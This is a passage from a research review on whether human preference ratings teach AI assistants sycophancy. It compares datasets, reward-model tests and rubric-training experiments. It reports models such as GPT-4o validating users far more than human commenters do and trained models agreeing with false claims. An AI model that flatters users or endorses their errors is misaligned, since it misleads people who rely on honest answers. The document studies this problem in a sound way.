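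Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors type a message, get answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the voters as real users of an open platform. Nobody hires them to write requests, so they have less reason than crowdworkers to invent an opinion just to have something to write.

The site exists for comparing models, though, so some visitors presumably come to test them, perhaps by stating a falsehood to see which model corrects it. A visitor who does this will vote for the correction. Kirk and colleagues add that the voters come from a narrow community and that the topics lean toward coding and practical tasks, where a user's claim is more likely to be about a bug than a political belief.

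### Community Alignment

Annotators wrote some of the prompts in Community Alignment, and Meta assigned them the others. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At each turn, an annotator chose the best of four answers. Most of these answers came from a model instructed to represent diverse values.

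Annotators started with assigned opening messages and later wrote their own. The researchers used a Llama model to generate 1,146 English prompts resembling user requests, and professional translators translated them into the other languages. Annotators wrote every message after the first in both kinds of conversation.

This limits the share of independent labels. Each conversation ran for two to four turns, and only the first could be an assigned prompt, so at least half of the comparisons are between answers to a message the annotator wrote. The median annotator made 67 comparisons in 26 conversations, so assigned prompts probably account for no more than about 39 percent of a typical annotator's comparisons.

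But an annotator's later messages don't necessarily express her own views. One of the researchers' example openings asks for help with a company culture statement for a luxury hair salon chain. An annotator who gets this prompt will probably write her next message as though she ran the salon, because the instructions require all of her messages to relate to each other. Shapira and colleagues count earlier turns as part of the prompt if they reveal the user's stance, so the "user" in such a conversation is a combination of the language model that wrote the opening and the annotator who wrote the later messages.

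The conversations that annotators opened themselves are a better source of sincere views. Zhang and colleagues borrowed PRISM's wording and asked annotators to talk about something important to them or that represented their values. They also told annotators to choose answers honestly, based only on their own opinion, and to ignore what the company or other people might value. These instructions probably encouraged annotators to choose answers they agreed with, at least on questions of value. Yet Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a smaller tilt toward agreeable answers in the resulting dataset, Community Alignment, than in HH-RLHF or Chatbot Arena. This suggests that annotators' preference for answers matching their own views does not strongly favor the user's side.

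The assigned openings and the annotators' own differ in topic. The researchers told Llama to avoid politics, misinformation, health, civil rights and several other sensitive subjects when it wrote the assigned ones, but they encouraged annotators to bring up religion, politics and family. Any difference between the two sets of labels could therefore come from the subject matter as easily as from whether annotators wrote the prompts themselves.

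One advantage of assigned prompts is that many people can rate answers to the same message. In Community Alignment, at least ten annotators rated answers to each of 2,582 prompts, whereas HH-RLHF and PRISM have one annotator per prompt. With ten raters, a researcher can see how opinion divides on a prompt and estimate what share of the pool holds a given view.

### InstructGPT and other independent ratings

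Different people wrote the prompts and rated the answers for most of the data OpenAI used to train InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from customers who had tried earlier versions of the model through a web interface. Contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. Customers supplied about four fifths of the prompts used to train the reward model.

The contractors wrote the remaining fifth. Some of these prompts were arbitrary tasks, some were instructions with worked examples, and some were based on uses that people had described when they applied for access. If prompts were assigned at random among the roughly 40 contractors, a contractor would get her own prompt about one time in 40, so even in this part of the data the rater would usually not be the person who wrote the prompt.

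Probably few of the customers' prompts stated a view. Nearly half asked the model to generate text, such as a story, and only about 8 percent were chat. Even when a customer wrote "I think," the view may not have been their own, because many customers were developers trying out a product and may have written as an imagined user.

OpenAI asked the contractors to infer what a prompt's writer wanted and to skip prompts whose purpose was very unclear. In borderline cases, they were to consider which answer they would rather receive from an assistant trying to help them with the task. During training, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

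Ouyang and colleagues described the contractors as mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. They agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time. OpenAI had selected them partly for how well their rankings matched those of its own researchers, which probably narrowed the range of opinion among them. The customers didn't represent the general public either, because they came from a waiting list that started with OpenAI employees.

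*OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) describes a public dataset, built by more than 13,000 volunteers, that also separated writing from ranking. The website divided the work into five steps, including writing opening prompts, adding replies as either the user or the assistant, and ranking the assistant's replies. Several volunteers could therefore write the user's messages in a single conversation. With so many volunteers, most rankings probably came from someone other than the prompt's author, although dividing the work wouldn't by itself stop a volunteer from ranking replies to her own prompt.

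Zhang and colleagues report a newer example of independent rating in the same paper as Community Alignment. They surveyed 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples of 3,000 in each of the five countries. Each respondent saw 20 of 60 prompts prepared in advance and picked a favorite from four answers to each, making about 300,000 choices in total. The prompts were everyday requests such as "Help me talk to my mom", so few of them stated a view that an answer could contradict. The survey was designed to measure how much people's preferences vary rather than to train an assistant. Zhang and colleagues note as a limitation that respondents judged answers to other people's prompts and might have applied different criteria to answers to their own.

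### Asking raters to judge for someone else

These datasets gave raters different instructions. Community Alignment told them to go by their own opinion, while InstructGPT told them to work out what someone else wanted. *CommunityBench* (2026), which tests how well models reflect the values of particular communities, required the three annotators for each item to set aside personal bias and judge solely by a written profile of the community.

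If raters follow an instruction like that, their own beliefs no longer affect the labels. But asking them to stand in for the prompt's author could bring back the effect that independent rating was supposed to remove. In the model from the previous section, raters from a pool split 60/40 prefer the agreeing answer 46 percent of the time when the prompt states the minority view. If in half of their choices they imagine holding the author's belief and favor it as much as the author would, they prefer the agreeing answer 58 percent of the time. If they do this in every choice, they prefer it 70 percent of the time, the same as if the prompt's author had rated the answers.

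So it matters what raters think the prompt's author wants. Someone who writes "I think people use only ten percent of their brains. Is that right?" is asking to be corrected if the figure is wrong. A contractor who infers this will favor the correction, while one who thinks the author is hoping for a yes will favor agreement. OpenAI's instruction fits either reading, and putting helpfulness ahead of truthfulness could tip a doubtful case toward agreement. InstructGPT's labels may therefore reflect pressure to agree even when someone other than the rater wrote the prompt.

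### The datasets side by side

The last column concerns views that a prompt states or implies. Many prompts in every dataset contain none.

| Dataset | Who wrote the prompt | Who rated the answers | Instruction to raters | Are stated views likely to be sincere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness | Crowdworker | The same crowdworker | Choose the more helpful and honest answer | Sometimes, but workers also had to invent material |
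| HH-RLHF, red-teaming | Crowdworker | The same crowdworker | Choose the more harmful answer | Rarely |
| Llama 2 | Paid annotator | The same annotator | Apply Meta's criteria for helpfulness or safety | Unknown, since the data are private |
| PRISM | Paid participant | The same participant | Score from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with no guidelines | Usually in values conversations, less surely in controversy ones |
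| Chatbot Arena | Website visitor | The same visitor | Vote for the better answer | Often, apart from questions meant to test the models |
| Community Alignment, annotator's own conversations | Paid annotator | The same annotator | Go solely by personal opinion | Usually |
| Community Alignment, assigned openings | Language model | Paid annotator | Go solely by personal opinion | No, because no person held them |
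| Community Alignment, replies after an assigned opening | Paid annotator | The same annotator | Go solely by personal opinion | Doubtful, since the annotator may be playing a part |
| InstructGPT, customers' prompts | OpenAI customer | Contractor | Infer the author's intent and put helpfulness first | Probably, unless the customer was writing as someone else |
| InstructGPT, contractors' prompts | Contractor | Probably a different contractor | Infer the author's intent and put helpfulness first | Doubtful, since contractors wrote them to order |
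| OpenAssistant | Volunteer | Probably other volunteers | Rank the assistant's replies | Unclear |
| Survey by Zhang and colleagues | Researchers | Survey respondent | Choose the preferred answer | No, because the researchers prepared the prompts |

The datasets in which people rated answers to their own prompts outnumber those in which they rated answers to other people's prompts, but only PRISM and part of Community Alignment asked people to talk about what they value and then rate the replies. These data are the most suitable for studying whether people prefer replies that agree with their own views, and PRISM also has a separate record of what its participants believe.

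### What is known about current practice

The papers describe how Anthropic and OpenAI worked in 2022, how Meta worked in 2023, and how Meta made a public dataset in 2025. Much less is public about the ratings used to train the assistants that companies sell now. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 lists data from labeling services, paid contractors, and users who agreed to let the company train on their conversations. The list doesn't show whether the contractors rated answers to their own prompts or what instructions they had.

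Researchers can replace the ratings even in a well-documented dataset. For one of their experiments, Zhang and colleagues kept PRISM's prompts and answers but discarded the participants' scores and had OpenAI's GPT-4o choose the preferred answers. A model trained on that version learns nothing from the participants' ratings of their own conversations, even though those participants wrote the prompts. AI raters are now common enough that the source of a company's prompts is weak evidence of who judged the answers.

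The thumbs-up ratings that users give in chat apps also come from the people who wrote the prompts. Outsiders can't estimate how much of an assistant's training rests on people judging answers to their own messages unless companies publish how much weight they give to ratings from users, contractors and AI judges.

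## Do labels from self-rated conversations favor agreement with the user?

They do on average, but the preference is modest and varies considerably between datasets. The first evidence came from HH-RLHF, whose crowdworkers rated answers to their own messages. Sharma and colleagues randomly sampled 15,000 comparisons from its helpfulness task and looked for the qualities that made workers more likely to choose an answer.

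GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and relevance to the request. Two of the features were how well an answer agreed with the preferences, biases and beliefs that the person had stated outright, and how well it agreed with those the person had implied. GPT-4 could also call the answers equal.

The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, which gives the probability that a worker prefers answer A to answer B as

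σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …),

where σ is the same function as in the Bradley–Terry model. For each feature, φ is 1 if A has more of it, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are equal. The weight α measures how much the feature matters. The regression was Bayesian: it started from the assumption that every weight was probably close to zero, and equally likely to be positive or negative, and the data then shifted those estimates.

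The regression predicted the worker's choice in 71.3 percent of held-out comparisons. A 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data was right about 72 percent of the time.

No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, so an answer with the most influential feature would beat an otherwise equal one about 56 percent of the time. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was among the most predictive features. It stayed near the top when the researchers refitted the regression on six subsets of the data and left out other features one at a time, although an authoritative tone sometimes mattered more. Truthful answers were also more likely to win.

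The regression controls for truthfulness, so raters didn't favor agreement only because users were often right, at least where GPT-4 could tell that they were. But the agreement feature covers preferences as well as beliefs. A user who says she is vegetarian and asks for a dinner recipe should prefer a meatless one, and that choice counts as matching her preferences. The separate relevance feature may account for some of these cases, but probably not all.

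The labels also contain some noise. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) developed a method for finding ratings that make a reward model worse. When people reviewed 100 of the comparisons it flagged in the original helpfulness data, they judged 47 to be mislabeled. That isn't an error rate for the whole dataset, because the method selected suspicious cases. Still, careless choices would pull most of the regression's effects toward zero, so the workers' real preferences may be somewhat stronger than the regression suggests.

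### Why the worker's motive stays hidden

A worker who preferred the agreeing answer may have believed what it said, or she may have liked having her message supported. When the rater is also the author, either motive can produce the same labels, as the earlier model showed, so the regression can't separate self-agreement from siding with the author.

People who rate answers to their own prompts may also favor agreement because they know more than anyone else about what they asked. *Search Arena* (2025), a study of more than 12,000 votes on assistants that search the web, says it is critical that the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because only that person knows the "hidden intent" behind it. If a user writes that her boss shouted at her, she knows whether he did. She can reasonably reject an answer that doubts her, while a stranger might like the same answer for its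 caution. This reason is weaker for HH-RLHF, where a worker may have made up the situation in the prompt.

### Measuring how far an answer agrees

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured agreement more directly in HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. They used an AI grader, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which worked in two stages:

1. It identified the user's claims and labeled each as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, religious or value-based, or unverifiable. It also estimated how open the user was to disagreement, and how much harm a wrongly agreeable or wrongly critical answer could do.
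2. It placed the answer's response to each claim on a scale from 0 to 6. The steps are strong challenge, soft challenge, clarifying questions, neutral, omission of a relevant concern, implicit validation and explicit validation.

The scale measures agreeability whether or not the user is right. A separate yes-or-no flag marks inappropriate agreement, meaning the answer fails to challenge a claim that needs correction. An answer confirming that the Earth orbits the Sun would score 6 without being flagged.

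The researchers graded only conversations that contained a claim: 18,060 from HH-RLHF, 12,759 from Chatbot Arena and 10,964 from Community Alignment. Community Alignment's annotators chose among four answers, so the researchers paired the chosen answer with each of the other three, giving 32,891 comparisons.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Agreeability gap | More agreeable, leaving out ties |
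|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 points | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 points | 52% |

The last column is calculated from the others. For HH-RLHF, it is 35.5 / (35.5 + 24.9), or about 59 percent. The figure for Chatbot Arena is also about 59 percent, so its gap is smaller because it has more ties, not because the preference is weaker. Ties explain much less of the difference for Community Alignment. With as few ties as HH-RLHF, its gap would rise from 1.5 to about 3 points, still far below the 10.6 points for HH-RLHF.

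A 59 percent win rate is a weak preference, but if the starting model agrees with the user half the time, idealized training with β = 3 would raise its agreement rate to about 75 percent.

That calculation treats every untied comparison as a mixed pair, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other opposes them, though many are not. A soft challenge counts as more agreeable than a strong one, even though both oppose the user. The gap also isn't adjusted for other qualities of the answers. In Chatbot Arena the two answers usually come from different models, and the more agreeable one may win because its model is better in general. Sharma and colleagues' regression adjusted for other features, which may partly explain why its largest effect gives a win rate nearer 56 percent than 59, although the two studies also define agreement differently.

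### Can the grader tell which answer agrees more?

The grader is fairly good at spotting inappropriate agreement. Three of the researchers labeled 299 answers, discussed the ones they disagreed on, and then finalized their labels. The grader matched the majority label on 92 percent of the answers, and in all 24 other cases it flagged an answer that most of the researchers considered acceptable. It did about as well on 99 other examples that five experts had labeled.

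Those tests don't show how well it ranks two answers by agreeability, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro regrade pairs from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Any two of the three graders gave the same verdict (first answer more agreeable, second more agreeable, or a tie) only 54 to 61 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.29 to 0.41. Many of the disagreements were over whether to call a tie.

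Random grading errors make a preference look weaker. If a grader got the direction backward in one out of five untied comparisons, a true win rate of 65 percent would appear as 59 percent. Errors shared by all three graders are more worrying. If they all mistook friendliness for agreement, they could find a preference for agreement among raters who only liked a friendly tone.

All three graders found a positive gap in all three datasets, so the direction is fairly secure, but the differences between datasets are less secure. With Claude as the grader, the gap was larger for Chatbot Arena (+10.2 points) than for HH-RLHF (+7.1). With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader, Community Alignment's gap rose to +3.4 points. Under Gemini's grades, excluding ties, annotators preferred the more agreeable answer 56 percent of the time in Community Alignment, 59 percent in HH-RLHF and 60 percent in Chatbot Arena.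 Community Alignment still came last, but by about 3 points instead of 6. The extra graders covered only some of the comparisons, which may account for part of the change.

### Agreement when the user is wrong

Raters who care only about accuracy will favor agreement whenever the user is right, so cases where agreement is inappropriate are more informative. The preferred answer was 2.3 points more likely than the other to contain inappropriate agreement in HH-RLHF, 2.0 points more likely in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 points more likely in Community Alignment.

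Bhattacharjee and colleagues take these small gaps as a sign that the preference weakens when agreement is unwarranted. But in 80 to 87 percent of comparisons, the grader flagged both answers or neither, so those comparisons can't show a preference. When it flagged only one, raters chose that answer about 58 percent of the time in HH-RLHF, 55 percent in Chatbot Arena and 50 percent in Community Alignment. The HH-RLHF workers thus favored inappropriate agreement nearly as strongly as agreement in general. A reward model would be trained on relatively few such comparisons, but they would still push it to score the wrong answer higher.

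Raters also disliked answers that challenged a sound claim. When only one of the two answers did this, raters chose it 26 percent of the time in Chatbot Arena, 41 percent in HH-RLHF and 39 percent in Community Alignment. That could reflect a concern for accuracy as easily as attachment to their own views.

The next table gives the agreeability gap in percentage points for particular kinds of claim. "Closed" and "open" describe how receptive the user seemed to disagreement.

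| Kind of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
| Valid, user closed | +19.3 | +21.8 | +8.6 |
| Valid, user open | +13.9 | +13.4 | +3.2 |
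| Invalid, user open | +6.7 | −3.5 | +4.1 |

The datasets differ most on invalid moral claims, where HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena are 20 points apart. People rated answers to their own messages in both, so authorship can't explain that gap. Sincerity might, because someone describing a real quarrel has a position to defend, while a crowdworker who needs something to type may not care who was right. Red-teaming labels, which tend to favor answers that reject what the worker wrote, could also have lowered the HH-RLHF figure if the sample included any.

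The figures for single rows may also be imprecise. The researchers reported any category with more than 100 comparisons, and the margin of error for a category near that minimum is around 13 points either way.

When the user's claim was valid, labels in all three datasets favored agreement more strongly if the user seemed closed to disagreement. This fits the expectation that self-agreement will be strongest for firmly held views. Chatbot Arena's visitors slightly preferred the less agreeable answer when they were wrong but seemed open to correction. Some may have been testing the models with a deliberate falsehood, and others may have wanted to know whether they were right.

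In Chatbot Arena, the gap rose from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones. Visitors to the site were thus more inclined to favor agreement when the stakes appeared higher, even though one might expect people to want the truth most when a mistake could hurt them. Among the HH-RLHF crowdworkers, who probably had little personal stake in the answers, the gap fell from 12.5 to 2.9. However, the grader could judge the stakes only from the conversation, and a visitor asking about a dangerous investment may have had no money in it.

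### How much of this comes from authorship?

In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, people rated answers to their own prompts and tended to prefer agreement, including some agreement that the grader flagged as inappropriate. This fits the author-coupling prediction, but independent raters can produce a similar average, as the pool split 90/10 did in the earlier illustration.

A dataset rated entirely by strangers would make a better comparison, but the audit doesn't include one. Community Alignment comes closest, because it assigned annotators some of their opening messages. It also differs from the other two datasets in several other ways, so its smaller gap may not be due to the weaker link between rater and user.

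Its conversations are more personal. About 37 percent of the graded examples involve the user's view of themselves, compared with 13 percent in HH-RLHF and 10 percent in Chatbot Arena, and moral and interpersonal claims are more common. This can't fully explain the smaller gap, because the gap is also smaller for valid factual claims, at 4.1 points compared with more than 14 in the other two datasets.

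Language does not seem to be responsible either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the analysis on the English part of Community Alignment and found a gap of only 0.7 points. Annotators in the United States favored agreement by 10.1 points on invalid factual claims but disfavored it by 14.2 points on contested claims about themselves. Each of these two figures rests on fewer than 400 comparisons, but they suggest that the small average may hide preferences in both directions.

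The deliberate variety of values in Community Alignment's answers may matter more. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." One answer offers comfort through faith, and another offers secular advice. A religious annotator may well choose the first because it matches her beliefs. But both answers accept that she is struggling, so the grader would probably call them equally agreeable. Self-agreement could therefore be strong in Community Alignment and barely affect the agreeability gap. A single model also wrote all four answers in most sets, which should reduce differences in quality and make annotators less likely to choose the more agreeable answer just because it is better written.

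Community Alignment's instruction to go by personal opinion should, if anything, have widened its gap. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the instructions and setting put raters in different roles. A Chatbot Arena visitor may simply vote for the answer they like, while a Community Alignment annotator may think more explicitly about values. The researchers conclude that the measured preference depends on who does the rating, which examples they see and what they are asked to judge. They recommend representative groups of annotators and more varied answers, which might reduce the reward for inappropriate agreement. Community Alignment has both, and three of the researchers helped create it. The explanation about roles is reasonable, but the audit compared finished datasets that differ in many ways, so it can't show which difference mattered.

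The result for Community Alignment is hard to reconcile with any simple version of the coupling account. Its annotators wrote at least half of the messages whose answers they rated. If most of the graded comparisons were self-rated and the views in them were sincere, rating answers to one's own prompts isn't enough to produce a large agreeability gap.

Assigned prompts could have diluted a larger effect only if they were very common. Suppose annotators preferred the more agreeable answer 59 percent of the time when expressing their own views, as in HH-RLHF, and 50 percent of the time otherwise. To bring the average down to Community Alignment's 52 percent, nearly three quarters of the untied comparisons would have to involve views that weren't the annotator's own. Assigned openings account for no more than about 39 percent of a typical annotator's comparisons. The rest of those three quarters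 would have to come from later messages in which annotators kept playing a role the opening had given them, such as the owner of a hair salon chain. The audit pools these later messages with the conversations that annotators opened themselves, so it can't show whether people favored agreement more when speaking for themselves.

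## Do raters who did not write the prompt still favor agreement with its author?

Raters who did not write a prompt sometimes still prefer an answer that endorses its author's mistake. Sharma and colleagues showed crowdworkers a message in which a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. The workers then chose between an answer that corrected the user and explained the error and one that made a convincing case that the user was right. The researchers stress that the worker "is not the user who believes the misconception", and they expected this separation to make the ratings more reliable.

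The researchers used 266 misconceptions, nearly half of them from TruthfulQA, a test set of common falsehoods, and *Maintenance Phase*, a podcast that debunks health fads. GPT-4 generated the rest, and one of the researchers checked them. To sort the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty, the team asked Anthropic's Claude 2 whether each one was true and recorded the probability it assigned to "true". "Climate change is a hoax" was in the easiest level, the belief that people use only ten percent of their brains was in the third, and the belief that the sun looks yellow from space was in the hardest.

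The researchers had an earlier Anthropic model write both answers. They instructed it to refute the belief in the correction and to deceive people subtly in the agreeing answer. They generated 4,096 versions of each agreeing answer and kept the one that a reward model scored highest, but they describe no such selection for the corrections. The workers therefore compared a polished false answer with a more ordinary correction. This suited the researchers' aim of imitating a very capable sycophantic model, but it probably made the false answers more attractive than those in typical training data.

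Five workers judged each pair, which gave 1,330 comparisons. They saw only the message and the two answers, and had to say which answer was better without looking anything up.

The workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They sometimes chose false answers even though they had not written the prompts.

The difficulty scale is rough. Claude 2 gave 76 percent of the misconceptions less than a 1 percent chance of being true, so about six of the eight levels differ by only fractions of a percentage point. Some of the hardest items, such as "vegan diets can prevent chronic disease", are debatable, and the researchers acknowledge that a few of their misconceptions may be true. In those cases, a worker who voted for the agreeing answer may have been right.

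Sharma and colleagues suggest combining more people's votes as one way to improve the ratings. This should work well against careless mistakes. If each worker had a 30 percent chance of choosing the falsehood, and they chose independently, a majority of five would choose it only about 16 percent of the time. But voting would strengthen an error that most workers shared, as in the lopsided pools described earlier.

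### Three reasons for the same vote

A worker might choose the answer that endorses the brain myth because she already believed the myth, because the answer persuaded her, or because she wanted to side with the user. To tell these reasons apart, Sharma and colleagues would have needed to know what she believed, but they do not describe measuring beliefs before or after the workers read the answers.

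Records of raters' identities and opinions are rare in this field. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) note in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that the available datasets typically contain prompts, answers and a mark for the preferred answer. Many include timestamps, but they don't reliably identify the raters, let alone describe their opinions.

Some invented numbers show how little the votes reveal by themselves. Suppose 30 percent of the votes on some misconception go to the agreeing answer, and workers follow their own beliefs nine times in ten. The earlier model gives several ways to reach that figure:

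- A quarter of the workers believed the misconception before they started.
- None of them believed it at first, but the agreeing answer convinced a quarter of them.
- None of them ever believed it, but they sided with the author in about 22 percent of their choices.

If workers vote for the answer they believe is correct only 70 percent of the time, a wrong answer that agrees with the user gets 30 percent of the votes even when every worker knows the truth and none of them cares what the user thinks. Some of the votes in the experiment may be this kind of noise.

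Prompts stating the opposite view would have helped to separate these explanations, since only a worker who sides with the prompt's author would switch answers when the author's view changed. But every prompt in the experiment stated the misconception, so we can't tell from the votes whether any worker would have switched.

Persuasion could still teach a model to match its users if the quality of the arguments depends on the user's view. In this experiment, only the agreeing answers were selected from thousands of versions. A developer's training data could have the same imbalance on both sides of a question, with the best-written answer always taking the user's side. If so, raters who cared only about the strength of the argument would reward agreement with every user, even if they didn't already share the user's belief or want to please anyone.

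The effect of difficulty is a clue to the workers' motives. Harder misconceptions are presumably more widely believed and harder to refute, so both prior belief and persuasion would produce more votes for the agreeing answer at the harder levels. Simple deference to the user would not, because a worker who always goes along with the user would do so as often about climate change as about the color of the sun. But workers might defer more when they know little about a subject, or when the error is harmless rather than a conspiracy theory. The easiest level includes the claim that the Sandy Hook school shooting was a hoax, which many people would not endorse even to be polite.

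The agreeing answers also contained little politeness for raters to reward. The model's instructions were to write a paragraph that would convince a reader of the claim, and they did not mention praising or comforting the user. The experiment is therefore better evidence that outside raters can be fooled than that they defer to whoever wrote the message.

It would have helped to ask the workers what they believed before and after they saw the answers. The researchers could then have set aside those who already held the misconception. They could also have divided the remaining workers into those who changed their minds and those who still thought the claim was false but voted for it anyway. Some of this last group would have been siding with the user, though others may just have liked the writing.

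### Comfort and hedging in preference datasets

A rater can also side with the author by preferring a gentler answer. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, treat sycophancy as excessive protection of a user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's term for the self-image that people want others to accept. They looked for three ways in which an answer can protect it:

- Validation means reassuring the user about their feelings or point of view.
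- Indirectness means hedging or making vague suggestions instead of giving clear guidance.
- Accepting the framing means going along with assumptions in the user's message that deserve a challenge.

They used GPT-4o to check for these behaviors in the preferred and rejected answers from four datasets. Three of the datasets, PRISM, LMSys and UltraFeedback, supplied answers to 1,445 requests for advice. They drew 10,000 random pairs from the fourth, HH-RLHF. The table shows how often each behavior appeared.

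| Behavior | Advice, preferred | Advice, rejected | HH-RLHF, preferred | HH-RLHF, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 38% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Indirectness | 58% | 54% | 47% | 41% |
| Accepting the framing | 18% | 19% | 55% | 55% |

The preferred answers were significantly more validating and more indirect in both samples, but only by 1 to 6 percentage points. Framing did not differ significantly.

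The result on accepting a user's assumptions matters most for user-matching, because that behavior is the closest of the three to agreeing with a stated view. Someone who asks how to win back a partner who "doesn't care about me" has stated a belief about the partner, and an answer can question that belief while still being kind to the user. The preferences in these datasets seem to favor kindness and hedging more than acceptance of the user's assumptions, although the test would miss a preference that appeared only on certain topics.

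None of the four datasets in the analysis appears to contain ratings by people judging answers to someone else's prompt, so the analysis provides little evidence about independent raters. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers and PRISM's participants rated answers to their own messages. The LMSys votes presumably came from visitors to Chatbot Arena, which LMSys runs, who did the same. UltraFeedback's ratings were independent of the prompt writers, but they came from GPT-4 rather than people.

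The advice figures combine GPT-4's ratings with those of people who judged replies to their own requests. They may show that people like to be reassured, but they can't show that raters who didn't write the prompt prefer replies that reassure its author.

*ELEPHANT* includes some evidence about how strangers treat an author, because Cheng and colleagues compared AI models with people who had answered strangers' requests for advice. These people validated the person asking in 22 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the models. They avoided giving direct guidance in 21 percent of cases, compared with 84 percent for the models.

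People who reply to strangers thus seem fairly blunt, which counts against the idea that outsiders instinctively protect an author's feelings. But someone who would quickly write a blunt reply might still prefer a gentler, more careful one when comparing the two.

### When an outsider takes the author's part

For borderline cases, OpenAI asked InstructGPT's contractors to imagine that they had written the prompt themselves. Raters who do this may start to react as an author would.

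Cheng (2025) reports two experiments on disputes between people, one of which used hypothetical disputes, with 1,604 participants in total. Participants who read sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship.

People can therefore become attached to one side of a quarrel they never had. A rater who imagines herself as the user could be influenced in the same way, and an answer that takes her side might make that side seem more reasonable. Her vote would then reflect both the answer's persuasion and her siding with the prompt's author. This is an inference from the experiment, because the results concern what participants thought of themselves and intended to do, not whether an outsider judging the same dispute would have preferred a different answer.

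AI models react to a similar change in point of view. Cheng and colleagues gave models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. They chose posts where the forum had judged the writer to be at fault. GPT-4o validated these writers 76 percentage points more often than human commenters did. When the researchers rewrote the posts in the third person, so that nobody was asking about their own behavior, the gap fell to 32 points.

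The rewritten version described the same events, but the person asking no longer had a side in the dispute. This suggests that much of GPT-4o's reassurance was a response to the person asking rather than a judgment of the events. However, the model's tendency to accept the post's framing rose from 34 to 41 points above the human level.

### AI judges as independent raters

When a developer uses an AI model to rate answers to people's messages, the views in those messages are the writers', not the model's. If the model favors answers that agree with the writer, that preference must come from its training, its instructions or the answers themselves.

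An AI judge may already tend to agree with people before anyone gives it instructions. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models at successive stages of training. After learning from example conversations but before preference training, the models scored at least 92 percent as high on three tests of sycophancy as they did after preference training. A model that tends to agree when it answers a user may not favor agreement when it grades someone else's answer, but a developer can't assume that an AI judge is neutral just because it didn't write the prompts.

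A reward model is also an automated judge, and Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. It scored the agreeing answer above a bare denial, such as "I don't think that's right", for 95 percent of the misconceptions. That figure overstates how much the model favored agreement, because the agreeing answers also had far more content than the denials. The agreeing answers usually scored below corrections that explained the error, although they still scored higher 45 percent of the time at the hardest level.

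The researchers then added an opening exchange in which the user admitted that their beliefs might be mistaken and asked for a factual assessment that ignored those beliefs. With this exchange added, the reward model more often picked a truthful answer as the best of many responses to each misconception.

The added exchange did not make the misconception any less false, so the reward model was favoring what the prompt's author seemed to want. This suggests that it will favor truthful answers if the author asks for them. But Anthropic had trained this reward model partly on HH-RLHF, whose workers rated answers to their own prompts. Its preference could have come from those authors' ratings, so it doesn't show how a model trained only on ratings from people who didn't write the prompts would behave.

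### Instructions that reward agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested more directly whether a judge's instructions can produce agreement. They started with 3,602 values that AI assistants had expressed in real conversations and selected 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favor sycophantic answers. These included supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Claude Opus then wrote scoring instructions, or rubrics, for each value. The request didn't mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics rewarded it explicitly. The social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

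Each value had two rubrics, one that emphasized it and one that suppressed it by favoring its opposite. The experiment then had three stages:

1. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, wrote several answers to each of 30,823 prompts from Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF.
2. An AI judge scored the answers according to one of the rubrics, and training made the model more likely to give answers that scored above the average for that prompt. The researchers repeated this for 1,000 steps with each rubric.
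3. They tested every trained model on the same 3,328 messages. Each contained a claim that was false, contested or impossible to verify, and a separate grader checked whether the model had agreed when it should have challenged the user.

Models trained with the emphasizing rubrics agreed inappropriately in 39.88 percent of cases, compared with 36.93 percent for the suppressing rubrics, a difference of 2.95 percentage points. They agreed inappropriately more often for all 20 values. The difference was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points, and was 3.97 points for social harmony.

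The researchers changed only the rubric within each pair, so any bias the judge had on the topics can't explain the difference. No prompt author took part in the scoring, so the instructions were enough to make the model agree more without anybody favoring their own beliefs.

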